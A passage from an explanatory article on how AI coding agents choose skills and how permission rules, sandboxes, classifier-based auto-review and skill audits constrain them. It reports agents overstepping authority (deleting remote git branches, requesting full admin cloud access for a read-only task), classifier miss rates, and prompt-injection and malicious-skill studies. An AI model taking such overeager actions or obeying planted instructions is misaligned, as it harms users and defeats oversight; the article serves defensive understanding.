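| Deployment | 20 | 1 | 20 / 21 ≈ 0.95 |

Loading unneeded documentation wastes a little context, but an unwanted deployment could show customers the wrong prices. Suppose the model is 80 percent likely to be right that the user wants each action. If we value a correct choice at 1, unneeded documentation at −0.1, and an unwanted deployment at −20, loading the documentation has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, so the model should load it. Deploying has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so the model should not deploy, even though the user probably wants it to.

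The values depend on the situation. B measures how much better acting is than waiting, so it is small when the user is at the keyboard and can type `/deploy-website` in a few seconds. If the page must go live at 6 a.m. and nobody will be awake, B might be 20, which would lower the threshold to 20 / 40, or 0.5. Horvitz similarly notes that users of LookOut lose more from the program's failure to act when they are in a hurry, and find an unwanted action more disruptive when they are concentrating on something else.

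C also depends on what happens after a skill is chosen. If a permission rule makes the harness wait for approval before the upload, starting the deploy skill by mistake wastes only some test runs and an approval request. If that reduces C to 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.33. But a documentation skill with outdated advice can harm the work, so its C may be well above 0.1.

### When to ask first

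Horvitz also considers asking the user. An unnecessary question is usually less harmful than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, asking is slightly worse than doing it. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a question costs the user k whether or not the action is wanted, and the user always answers correctly. Taking inaction as zero, asking has an expected value of pB − k, and acting has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. Asking is then better than doing nothing when p > k/B, and acting is better than asking when p > 1 − k/C. With k = 0.1 and the same costs and benefits as before:

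| Skill | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Below 0.09 | Never | Above 0.09 |
| Deployment | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.995 | Above 0.995 |

Asking about the documentation is never worthwhile because the question is as much trouble as the mistake it would prevent. The agent should ask about deployment in nearly every case where the user might plausibly want to deploy.

How disruptive a question is depends partly on when it is asked. Horvitz's team timed people reading messages and found that they took longer to start scheduling when the message was longer, up to a point. LookOut delayed its offers to match. An agent could likewise wait until the tests have passed before it asks about deploying, since a failed test would make the question pointless.

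The user may not answer a question. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help, and then withdrew the question. An unattended agent also needs a rule for unanswered questions. For a routine deployment, the safe rule is to leave the site as it is.

LookOut also had two gentler options. In manual mode, it could put a red check mark on its icon to show that it would have acted, and the user could click or ignore it. When it couldn't determine the date of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week instead of guessing a day. An agent could similarly suggest that the user type `/deploy-website`, or it could complete most of the task at little risk by running the tests and building a private preview, then leave the upload to the user.

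### Why the model's confidence is a poor guide

The formula uses the probability that the user wants the action. LookOut estimated this with a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. It kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Its estimate therefore came from examples of the behaviour it was trying to predict.

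Even an estimate like this can be wrong. Horvitz doesn't report how closely LookOut's probabilities matched what users wanted. Half of the training messages concerned scheduling, but perhaps only a tenth of a person's real mail does. If the classifier's estimates reflected the training mix, a reported probability of 0.9 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.5 for that person, at least until the program had learned from more of their mail.

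An agent's model normally either requests a skill or doesn't, and the harness receives only the request, without a probability that the user wants the action. A developer could prompt the model for a confidence estimate, but the estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that when it is 95 percent, the user wants the action about 95 percent of the time. There are several reasons not to assume that the estimate is calibrated.

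A model's confidence that a skill fits a task doesn't show that the user wants the skill run now. The model can be nearly certain, and correct, that the deploy skill fits a finished pricing page when the user doesn't want the page to go live until noon.

A model's decision to load a skill also depends on factors unrelated to the user's wishes. In Vercel's tests, adding one instruction more than doubled skill use, even though the tasks needed the skills no more than before. The models that Su and colleagues tested loaded skills no more often when they needed them than when they didn't. Neither result measures calibration directly, but both suggest that a model's decision to load a skill is weak evidence that the skill is needed.

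Errors in the estimate matter much more when the threshold is high. If the model estimates a 0.9 probability that the user wants the documentation and the true probability is 0.5, loading it is still correct, because both numbers are far above the threshold of 0.09. If the model estimates a 0.97 probability that the user wants a deployment and the true probability is 0.85, deploying looks justified but has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.15.

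It is also hard to test whether a model meets a high threshold. Showing that it is right more than 95 percent of the time would take about 60 trials without an error, and few teams would run that test on a live website. They can instead test which requests cause the skill to load. Anthropic's `skill-creator` plugin generates some prompts that should load a skill and others that shouldn't, measures how often the skill loads as intended, and proposes changes to the description. The result is an average over the test prompts and may not apply to a particular request, but it can reveal a skill that loads when it shouldn't.

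Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, without calculating utilities, and LookOut let its users do so. Current agents offer a cruder version. Setting `disable-model-invocation: true` on the deploy skill prevents the model from starting it, however confident the model is that the user wants a deployment. The skill runs only when the user types the command, which is much better evidence of what the user wants than the model's estimate.

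## How are an agent's tool permissions set and enforced?

Even if the model can't start the deploy skill, it could still upload the website with an ordinary shell command. To control the upload, a team needs a permission rule, which the harness checks before it runs a tool call.

### Hiding a tool, forbidding it and blocking it

Suppose a team doesn't want its agent to upload the website at all. In Claude Code, the shell tool has the name `Bash`, and a file called CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions for the project. The team has several options:

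| Method | What the model sees | If the model requests the upload anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the deploy skill out of the catalogue | The shell tool, but no deployment instructions | The harness treats it like any other command |
| Write "Never upload the website" in CLAUDE.md | The shell tool and the instruction | The harness treats it like any other command |
| Add the deny rule `Bash(npm run upload *)` | The shell tool | The harness blocks the command |
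| Add the deny rule `Bash` | No shell tool | The harness runs no shell commands at all |

Anthropic explains that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A model can follow an instruction nearly every time and still break it once, or misunderstand it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches (versions of a project's code stored on a server).

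Denying `Bash` entirely hides the tool from the model and blocks it, so the agent can't run the tests either. With the narrower rule, the model still sees the shell tool, so it may waste a turn requesting the upload and reading the refusal, but it can build and test the site.

### One command, step by step

Claude Code has three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the harness wait for a person's approval, and an allow rule lets a call run without approval. A team that does want deployments, with a person confirming each upload, might write:

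```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(rm *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm run upload *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "Bash(npm run *)"]
  }
}
```

The `*` stands for any text, and the `rm` command deletes files. Now the model requests `npm run build && npm run upload`, which builds the pages and, if the build succeeds, uploads them.

1. The harness runs any hooks the team has set up for tool calls. A hook can block the call at this point. If it approves the call, the deny and ask rules still apply.
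2. The harness splits the command at `&&` into a build and an upload.
3. It checks the deny rules. Neither part matches.
4. It checks the ask rules. The upload matches, so the harness shows the user the command and waits.

The allow rule `Bash(npm run *)` also matches both parts, but it has no effect because the ask rule comes first. A more specific rule doesn't get priority either. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `aws *` blocks every command to Amazon's cloud service, even one that matches a narrower allow rule.

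If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the harness prompts a person before most actions. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews them. In `dontAsk` mode, the harness blocks anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

| Command | Matching rules | Manual | Auto | `dontAsk` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
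| `npm run build` | Allow | Runs | Classifier reviews it | Runs |
| `npm run upload` | Ask and allow | Asks | Asks | Blocked |
| `rm -r old-pages` | Deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `python scripts/check_site.py` | None | Asks | Classifier reviews it | Blocked |

In auto mode, the build goes to the classifier because Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, including those for `npm run`, which can start any program the project defines. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

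Small differences in a pattern change which commands it covers. `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every git command. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls`, which lists files, but not the unrelated program `lsof`. `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, covers both.

Claude Code also makes it harder to allow an action than to block one. When several commands are joined into one, the joined command runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. Similarly, when a file in the project is a link to a file elsewhere, an allow rule must match both locations, while a deny rule needs to match only one.

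These rules match text, so they cover a command as the model usually writes it. Anthropic cautions that they are not a security boundary around a program and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the command is written.

Other products may apply similar rules in a different order. Docker's agent software has the same three lists but checks deny, then allow, then ask. With equivalent rules, the broad allow rule for `npm run` would match first, so the upload wouldn't trigger the ask rule. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule wherever a person should confirm. A team that moves its rules between products should test them again.

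### Combining user, project and organisation settings

Permission rules in Claude Code can come from the user's settings, a shared project file, the command line, or managed settings deployed by an organisation's administrators. A deny rule from any of these sources blocks the tool call, even if a rule from another source allows it.

User and project settings cannot override a managed rule, and administrators can make managed settings the only source of rules. One reason to do so is that on a personal setup, some extensions can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. Managed settings prevent this by default.

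A project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. Otherwise, opening a downloaded project could give an agent permissions that the user never chose. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they only restrict what the agent can do.

Users also add rules as they work. When someone answers a permission prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in that project. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

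### Approval modes and sandboxes

Course slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxes, which limit what an agent can touch, from approvals, which determine when it must ask for permission. A sandbox's limits apply whether or not anyone approved the command.

Codex has a separate setting for each question. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox modes and approval policies, which users can combine:

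| Product and setting | What can run without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | File reads in the project and read-only commands |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project |
| Claude Code, `plan` | Research, with edits normally blocked until the user approves a plan |
| Claude Code, auto | Whatever the rules allow or the classifier approves |
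| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything that no deny or ask rule covers |
| Codex, `read-only` with `on-request` | File reads |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Edits and commands in the project, without network access |
| Codex, `workspace-write` with `never` | The same, with no option to ask for more |
| Codex, `danger-full-access` with `never` | Everything |

For a project under version control, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. The deploy skill's tests and build would normally run without interruption. Codex would stop for approval before the upload, because it needs the network, and again before `check_site.py` requested the live pages.

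Codex's sandbox is on by default for work on the user's own computer, and the operating system enforces it. The sandbox makes some project folders read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds settings for the agent. In OpenAI's cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container, offline by default, and the system removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts. For example, an agent without a server's password can't deploy a website to that server, even if the model issues the command.

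Claude Code's sandbox is separate from its permission modes and works alongside them. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox. The sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, so a team may need both the sandbox and permission rules.

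When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs most commands inside it without asking, even if the user has an ask rule for the whole shell tool. It still asks before running a command that matches a more specific ask rule, such as the one for the upload.

A sandbox doesn't block actions within its limits, even if the user doesn't want them. Anthropic warns, for example, that sandboxed commands can still delete the working directory.

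### What a skill's `allowed-tools` field does

The Agent Skills specification describes the `allowed-tools` field as a list of tools that the skill's author has pre-approved, though the name suggests a limit. In Claude Code, the field works like a temporary allow rule. If the deploy skill lists the upload command, the harness can run the upload without asking until the user sends another message. But under the rules above, the harness would still ask, because the ask rule takes precedence.

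The field doesn't remove any tools, so while the deploy skill is active, the model can still request every other tool it had, subject to the usual rules and mode. A team that wants to keep a skill from deleting files should add a deny rule, though that rule will also apply to the agent's other work.

Codex has a separate approval category for scripts that come with skills. Under its most detailed approval policy, the user can choose whether Codex shows approval prompts for these scripts or rejects the requests automatically. According to the specification, support for `allowed-tools` varies, so a skill author can't count on the field to remove prompts in Codex and would need to test it in any product before relying on it as a restriction.

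### Hints from MCP servers

An MCP server can attach hints to its tools. `readOnlyHint` indicates that a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` indicates that it may delete or overwrite something. The web hosting company's server might mark its status tool as read-only and its upload tool as destructive. An application could then run status checks without approval and ask the user before each upload.

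The server's developer writes these hints, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code. A developer might forget to update a read-only hint after adding a way to write data, or might mislabel a tool on purpose. The MCP specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

If an application relies on a mistaken read-only hint, the user may lose data, while a mistaken destructive hint only causes an unnecessary prompt. Codex and Claude Code both let a server's labels add caution but not cancel it. Codex accounts for the difference in harm by always requiring approval for a tool with a destructive hint, even if the tool also has a read-only one. In Claude Code, if a server marks a tool as requiring user interaction, an allow rule doesn't remove the prompt.

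### Account scopes

The connected service can also enforce its own limits. When a user connects an agent to an outside account, the service usually issues an access token, a credential sent with each request. The token's scopes define what its holder may do. For example, if a Gmail token is limited to the `gmail.readonly` scope, Google's servers reject any request to send a message with it, even if the harness allows the request.

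Scopes are useful because they don't depend on the harness interpreting a command correctly. But they are coarse, so a token that permits sending email generally permits sending it to anyone, and the harness or the user still has to check each message.

A scope also gives little protection if it is broader than the task needs, and an agent may choose the scope itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the change.

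Organisations can require approval prompts for tools from connected services. If an administrator sets a claude.ai connector's tool to "ask" and that setting reaches Claude Code, Claude Code prompts the user even if the user has a rule allowing the tool. In `dontAsk` mode, where nobody can answer the prompt, the harness blocks the call.

### How often people approve

Permission prompts protect users only if people read them, and most people approve nearly every request. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent in its article on building auto mode and 97 percent in August 2026. The rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe.

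Anthropic also ran an experiment that tests attention more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

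| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

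The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than a programmer would at work. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, designed the comparison, and its report omits how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes didn't change.

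Many users avoid prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`, which leaves the user few chances to catch a harmful program.

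### How far a sandbox reduces prompts

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of sandboxing with 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone for approval.

That doesn't mean the sandbox removed 93 percent of prompts, because a harness without one would also have let some of the 10,000, such as file reads, run without a prompt. The ratio also depends on the work. An agent that mostly calls outside services will cross the boundary more often than one that edits files.

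Codex's Auto-review feature has a second agent, instead of the user, review only those requests that already need approval. It doesn't enlarge the sandbox, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Of 720 requests, the second agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the number of interruptions fell from 720 to 3.

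### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. The harness first applies the user's rules and approves most read-only actions and edits inside the project. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go through these steps:

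1. The harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and tool results, which might contain instructions that an attacker has planted.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
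4. If it still objects, the harness blocks the action and tells the agent why. The agent can then look for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages allow the classifier to distinguish a deployment the user requested from one the agent initiated. The classifier blocks production deployments by default, so a request for one should name it clearly.

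The classifier also considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but the harness doesn't save them as rules. If it compacts a long conversation and the summary omits the message, the limit is lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can block a safe action (a false positive) or allow a dangerous one (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured false negatives on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

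| Stage | Safe actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode far less disruptive but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic ran these tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, which may do better.

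In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Automatic skill selection has the same difficulty in inferring what a user's request covers.

Published error rates vary widely with the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test on 253 actions in which auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the dangerous ones. This table puts it beside the other results:

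| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | n/a |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 11% | n/a |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks on auto mode | 7% | n/a |
| Stress test summarised by BestHub | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions in Codex | 9.7% | n/a |
| Trębacz and colleagues, requests that Codex users had approved | n/a | 0.9% |

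Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic. The classifier missed 12 percent of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. Apollo had already shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

The stress test used requests that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do, so it probably contained more borderline cases than ordinary work. A language model also did the first labelling of actions as safe or dangerous, with some human checks. Still, the miss rate was 70.3 percent even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, far above 17 percent. This gap suggests that auto mode's reliability depends heavily on how clearly a request defines what the agent may do.

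The 0.9 percent figure for Codex is calculated as if every request that a user approved was safe. People approve nearly everything, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been correct.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would block about 40 safe actions and 8 dangerous ones, and miss the other 2. At the stress test's miss rate, it would miss 8 of the 10. A person who caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the paid testers would miss 8 or 9.

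### Do fewer prompts make agents safer?

Anthropic argues that auto mode can be at least as safe as manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and the gap could exist because they tended to keep manual approval for riskier work. The sample also covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm.

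Another test examined prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each system:

| System | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Attacks that succeeded with approvals turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

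The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so the result is little evidence of how much the classifier adds. Codex's reviewer seems to have made a larger difference, cutting successful attacks by about 70 percent. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Automatic review also has practical benefits. People turn off permission prompts that are tiresome enough, and even an imperfect classifier is better than no check. An agent that has to wait for approval every few minutes can't work overnight. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes, although the people who adopt it may already be heavier users.

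One reason for human review is that a person may have information a classifier lacks, such as when the marketing team will announce the new prices. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and that it doesn't guarantee security. Auto-review also isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

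A team can use automatic review for most actions and keep human review for a few. For the deploy skill, it could run the tests and the build in a sandbox, deny file deletion, and keep the ask rule for the upload, which produces a prompt even in auto mode. Each deployment would then prompt a person once, for a decision they are well placed to make. The decline over the testers' sessions suggests that people would read a rare prompt more carefully than their fiftieth of the day, though even early in a session the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

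## What risks come with tools and skills written by others?

Permission rules limit what an agent can do, but the model decides what to attempt by reading text that a stranger may have written. A tool's supplier writes the description that the model uses to decide whether to call it, and whoever writes a skill provides instructions that enter the model's context and guide its later steps.

Suppose a team downloads a deploy skill from a public marketplace instead of writing its own. Three things could go wrong:

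- The description might exaggerate, so that the model chooses this skill over a better one.
- The instructions might serve someone other than the user, for example by sending the server's password to the author.
- The author might be honest but careless, so that `check_site.py` has a bug or depends on software with a known security flaw.

### Descriptions that win selection unfairly

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested whether wording alone can change a model's choice of tool. The competing tools were identical except for their descriptions. When one sentence of praise was added to a tool's description, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as its unedited competitor. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times.

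Both models are old, but the problem is hard to remove entirely, because a model has little besides the description to judge a tool by. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites later work in which description quality affected which of five equivalent MCP servers a model chose. It also cites studies in which carefully tuned descriptions led models to prefer malicious tools.

A model should favor a tool whose description tells it more about what the tool does, but praise doesn't provide that information. The user may never notice if the model picks a worse tool, since a slower or more expensive one can still finish the job. A permission rule that allows both tools won't prevent that choice. A team can avoid the problem by connecting only one tool for each job.

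### Instructions that serve someone else

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, added unwanted instructions to 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that used them. They tested 202 combinations of instruction and task in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with models from late 2025.

Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried these out in 8.5 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.9 percent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3 percent. Whether other instructions were harmful depended on the situation. For example, copying a document to an outside server is a leak unless the company has approved that server. Agents with no policy to go by followed these instructions in 41 to 79 percent of runs, though not all of those runs were clearly mistakes.

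Warning the model helped only partly. The next table averages three models on the instructions that depended on the situation:

| | Harmful text in the skill's body | Also in its description |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Policy that forbids the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |

Adding one sentence to the description undid most of the warning's benefit. Descriptions load first, so this text can influence the model before it opens the skill.

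Agents were also more likely to do harm when the harmful step was in a bundled script. For the plainly harmful instructions, the rate of harm was 62.8 percent with a script and 53.7 percent with text alone. In many cases, the model ran the script without checking it, so it could not refuse based on the contents.

Newer models may do better. In Anthropic's commissioned test, recent Claude models resisted nearly every instruction that an attacker had planted in a web page or file. But that result may not carry over to skills. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some defences look for instructions in material that should contain only data. A skill consists of instructions, so such a defence can't separate the bad ones from the rest.

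### How many public skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills with problems range from nearly half to fewer than one in 600, mainly because the studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that someone could exploit. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored malicious intent separately from the damage a skill could do. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of existing scanners, programs that check skills for danger. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), people reviewed suspicious skills and decided which were malicious.

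| Audit | Sample | Method | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | Automated analysis of the files | 26.1% had a vulnerability |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills, with scanner results for part of them | Comparison of scanners | 3.8% to 41.9% flagged, depending on the scanner |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings | Models judged the files and a test run | 5.4% scored as a threat, 49% carried some risk |
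| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 skills | Automated flags, then human review | 0.27% judged malicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Pattern search, sandbox runs, then human review | 4.4% suspicious, 0.16% judged malicious |

In an audit by Liu and colleagues, a search for suspicious patterns flagged 4,287 skills. Of these, 762 did something suspicious in a sandbox, and two researchers judged 157 to be malicious. One publisher, who imitated well-known brands, accounted for 54.1 percent of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157.

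Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 reviewed cases and confirmed 95. They judged 34 benign and 28 risky or unclear. Counting only the confirmed cases would lower the share to about 0.1 percent. But Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that matched a pattern, so they could have missed malicious skills that matched none.

Holzbauer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a model compare each skill with the software project around it in 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged. Only 15 of the flagged cases, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. That percentage does not apply to all skills, and an attacker might fool the comparison by writing a project to match a malicious skill.

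The 5.4 percent from Pandey and colleagues falls in between because a model made the judgement and their human review of the flagged listings was unfinished. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat openly offered tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use.

These percentages don't measure how many people were harmed, since a malicious skill on a marketplace may not have harmed anyone. But Yang and colleagues describe a real campaign, discovered in February 2026, that put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

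### Faults without bad intent

Honest mistakes are probably much more common than malice. Pandey and colleagues rated listings by exposure, meaning how much damage a skill could do. Among the listings with high or critical exposure, 1,306 showed no sign of bad intent, about four times as many as those that did.

*SkillProbe* (2026) reports that in the audit of 31,132 skills, those with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability as those without. Publishing a skill can also put its author at risk. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords and access keys in published skills, and anyone who downloaded the files could have used them.

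### Names and popularity as evidence

Marketplaces have added skills faster than anyone can review them. Li and colleagues counted about 2.01 million public skills, including copies of the same skill from different sources, with 33,692 added on April 7, 2026. If 0.1 to 0.27 percent of the 2.01 million were malicious, there would be roughly 2,000 to 5,400 malicious skills.

Copies also make skill names unreliable. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills for Extending Large Language Model Functionality* (2026) found that a few skill names appeared more than 100 times in one marketplace. Someone who installs a skill that a colleague recommended by name may therefore get a different one from the one the colleague used.

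Few users leave feedback that could help others judge a skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, and that 77.86 percent of the listings had no stars or comments. Popular skills aren't reliably safer. On SkillsMP, another marketplace, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 5.8 percent of the least-starred skills in their sample and 6.6 percent of the most-starred. On ClawHub, the rate fell from 4.6 percent of the least-downloaded skills to 2.0 percent of the most-downloaded. More popular skills also carried more risk on both sites, probably because they do more.

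### What a person approves

With progressive disclosure, a person who decides whether to install a skill from its name and description has seen only what the model loads at discovery. Most of the skill's content may be in parts the person hasn't read. Of the 163 skills in the *Scientific Agent Skills* library (2026), 154 include reference documents, 105 include scripts (651 script files in all), and only three consist of a single file.

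In the deploy skill, the agent reads `rollback.md` only when a page fails to load. A harmful line in that file could go unread through months of successful deployments, so watching the skill work once wouldn't reveal it. *SkillSentry* (2026) warns that a test may lack the file, password or response that triggers a hidden step. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the listings could run shell commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so during a test run.

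A skill's frontmatter isn't a reliable summary of what it can do. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable frontmatter declared any tools in `allowed-tools`, and 59 percent of those 770 understated the skill's capabilities.

A skill's behavior can also change after a person has approved it. Its instructions might tell the agent to read a web page that the author later edits, or to install the latest version of other software. Of the 2,871 listings that relied on outside software, 99 percent did not specify an exact version for at least one piece of it.

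The skill's source may change hands too. The marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory direct users to files on GitHub instead of distributing their own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects, which an outsider could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and alerted the marketplaces.

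### Reviewing the folder, fixing the version and signing

The most direct defence is to read every file, including the scripts and reference documents, before installing the skill. This can catch all three kinds of problem, but it is slow, and many users can't judge code. The reviewer also has to follow links to outside material, which may change after the review.

Fixing the version, or "pinning" it, keeps the team on the exact files it reviewed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes doing this with a lockfile, which records the installed skills and includes a hash, a short string computed from the record. If someone later tampers with the record, the hash no longer matches.

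Support for managing skill versions and the software they depend on is patchy. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that, of the marketplaces it studied, only ClawHub provided version information. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that programs for installing skills lack systematic ways to manage the other software a skill needs or to warn about known flaws in that software. Pinning a skill to one version also delays fixes, so a team has to review and install updates from time to time.

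A digital signature lets a user check who issued a set of files and whether anyone has altered them since. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that signing in established software collections such as npm and PyPI focuses on proving who built a package. Careless or dishonest authors can sign their skills too, so a valid signature doesn't show that a skill is safe.

The next table shows how these defences would work for the downloaded deploy skill:

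| Problem | Reading the whole folder | Fixing the version | Checking the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rollback.md` contains a harmful line from the start | Can reveal it | No help | No help |
| The author releases a harmful update | Helps only if someone reads the update | Keeps the old version in use | No help |
| An outsider takes over the project and replaces the files | Helps only if someone reads the new files | Keeps the old version in use | Reveals the change, unless the outsider also has the author's key |
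| The skill relies on a web page that later changes | Can reveal the link, but not the later content | No help | No help |
| `check_site.py` has a bug | May reveal it | No help | No help |

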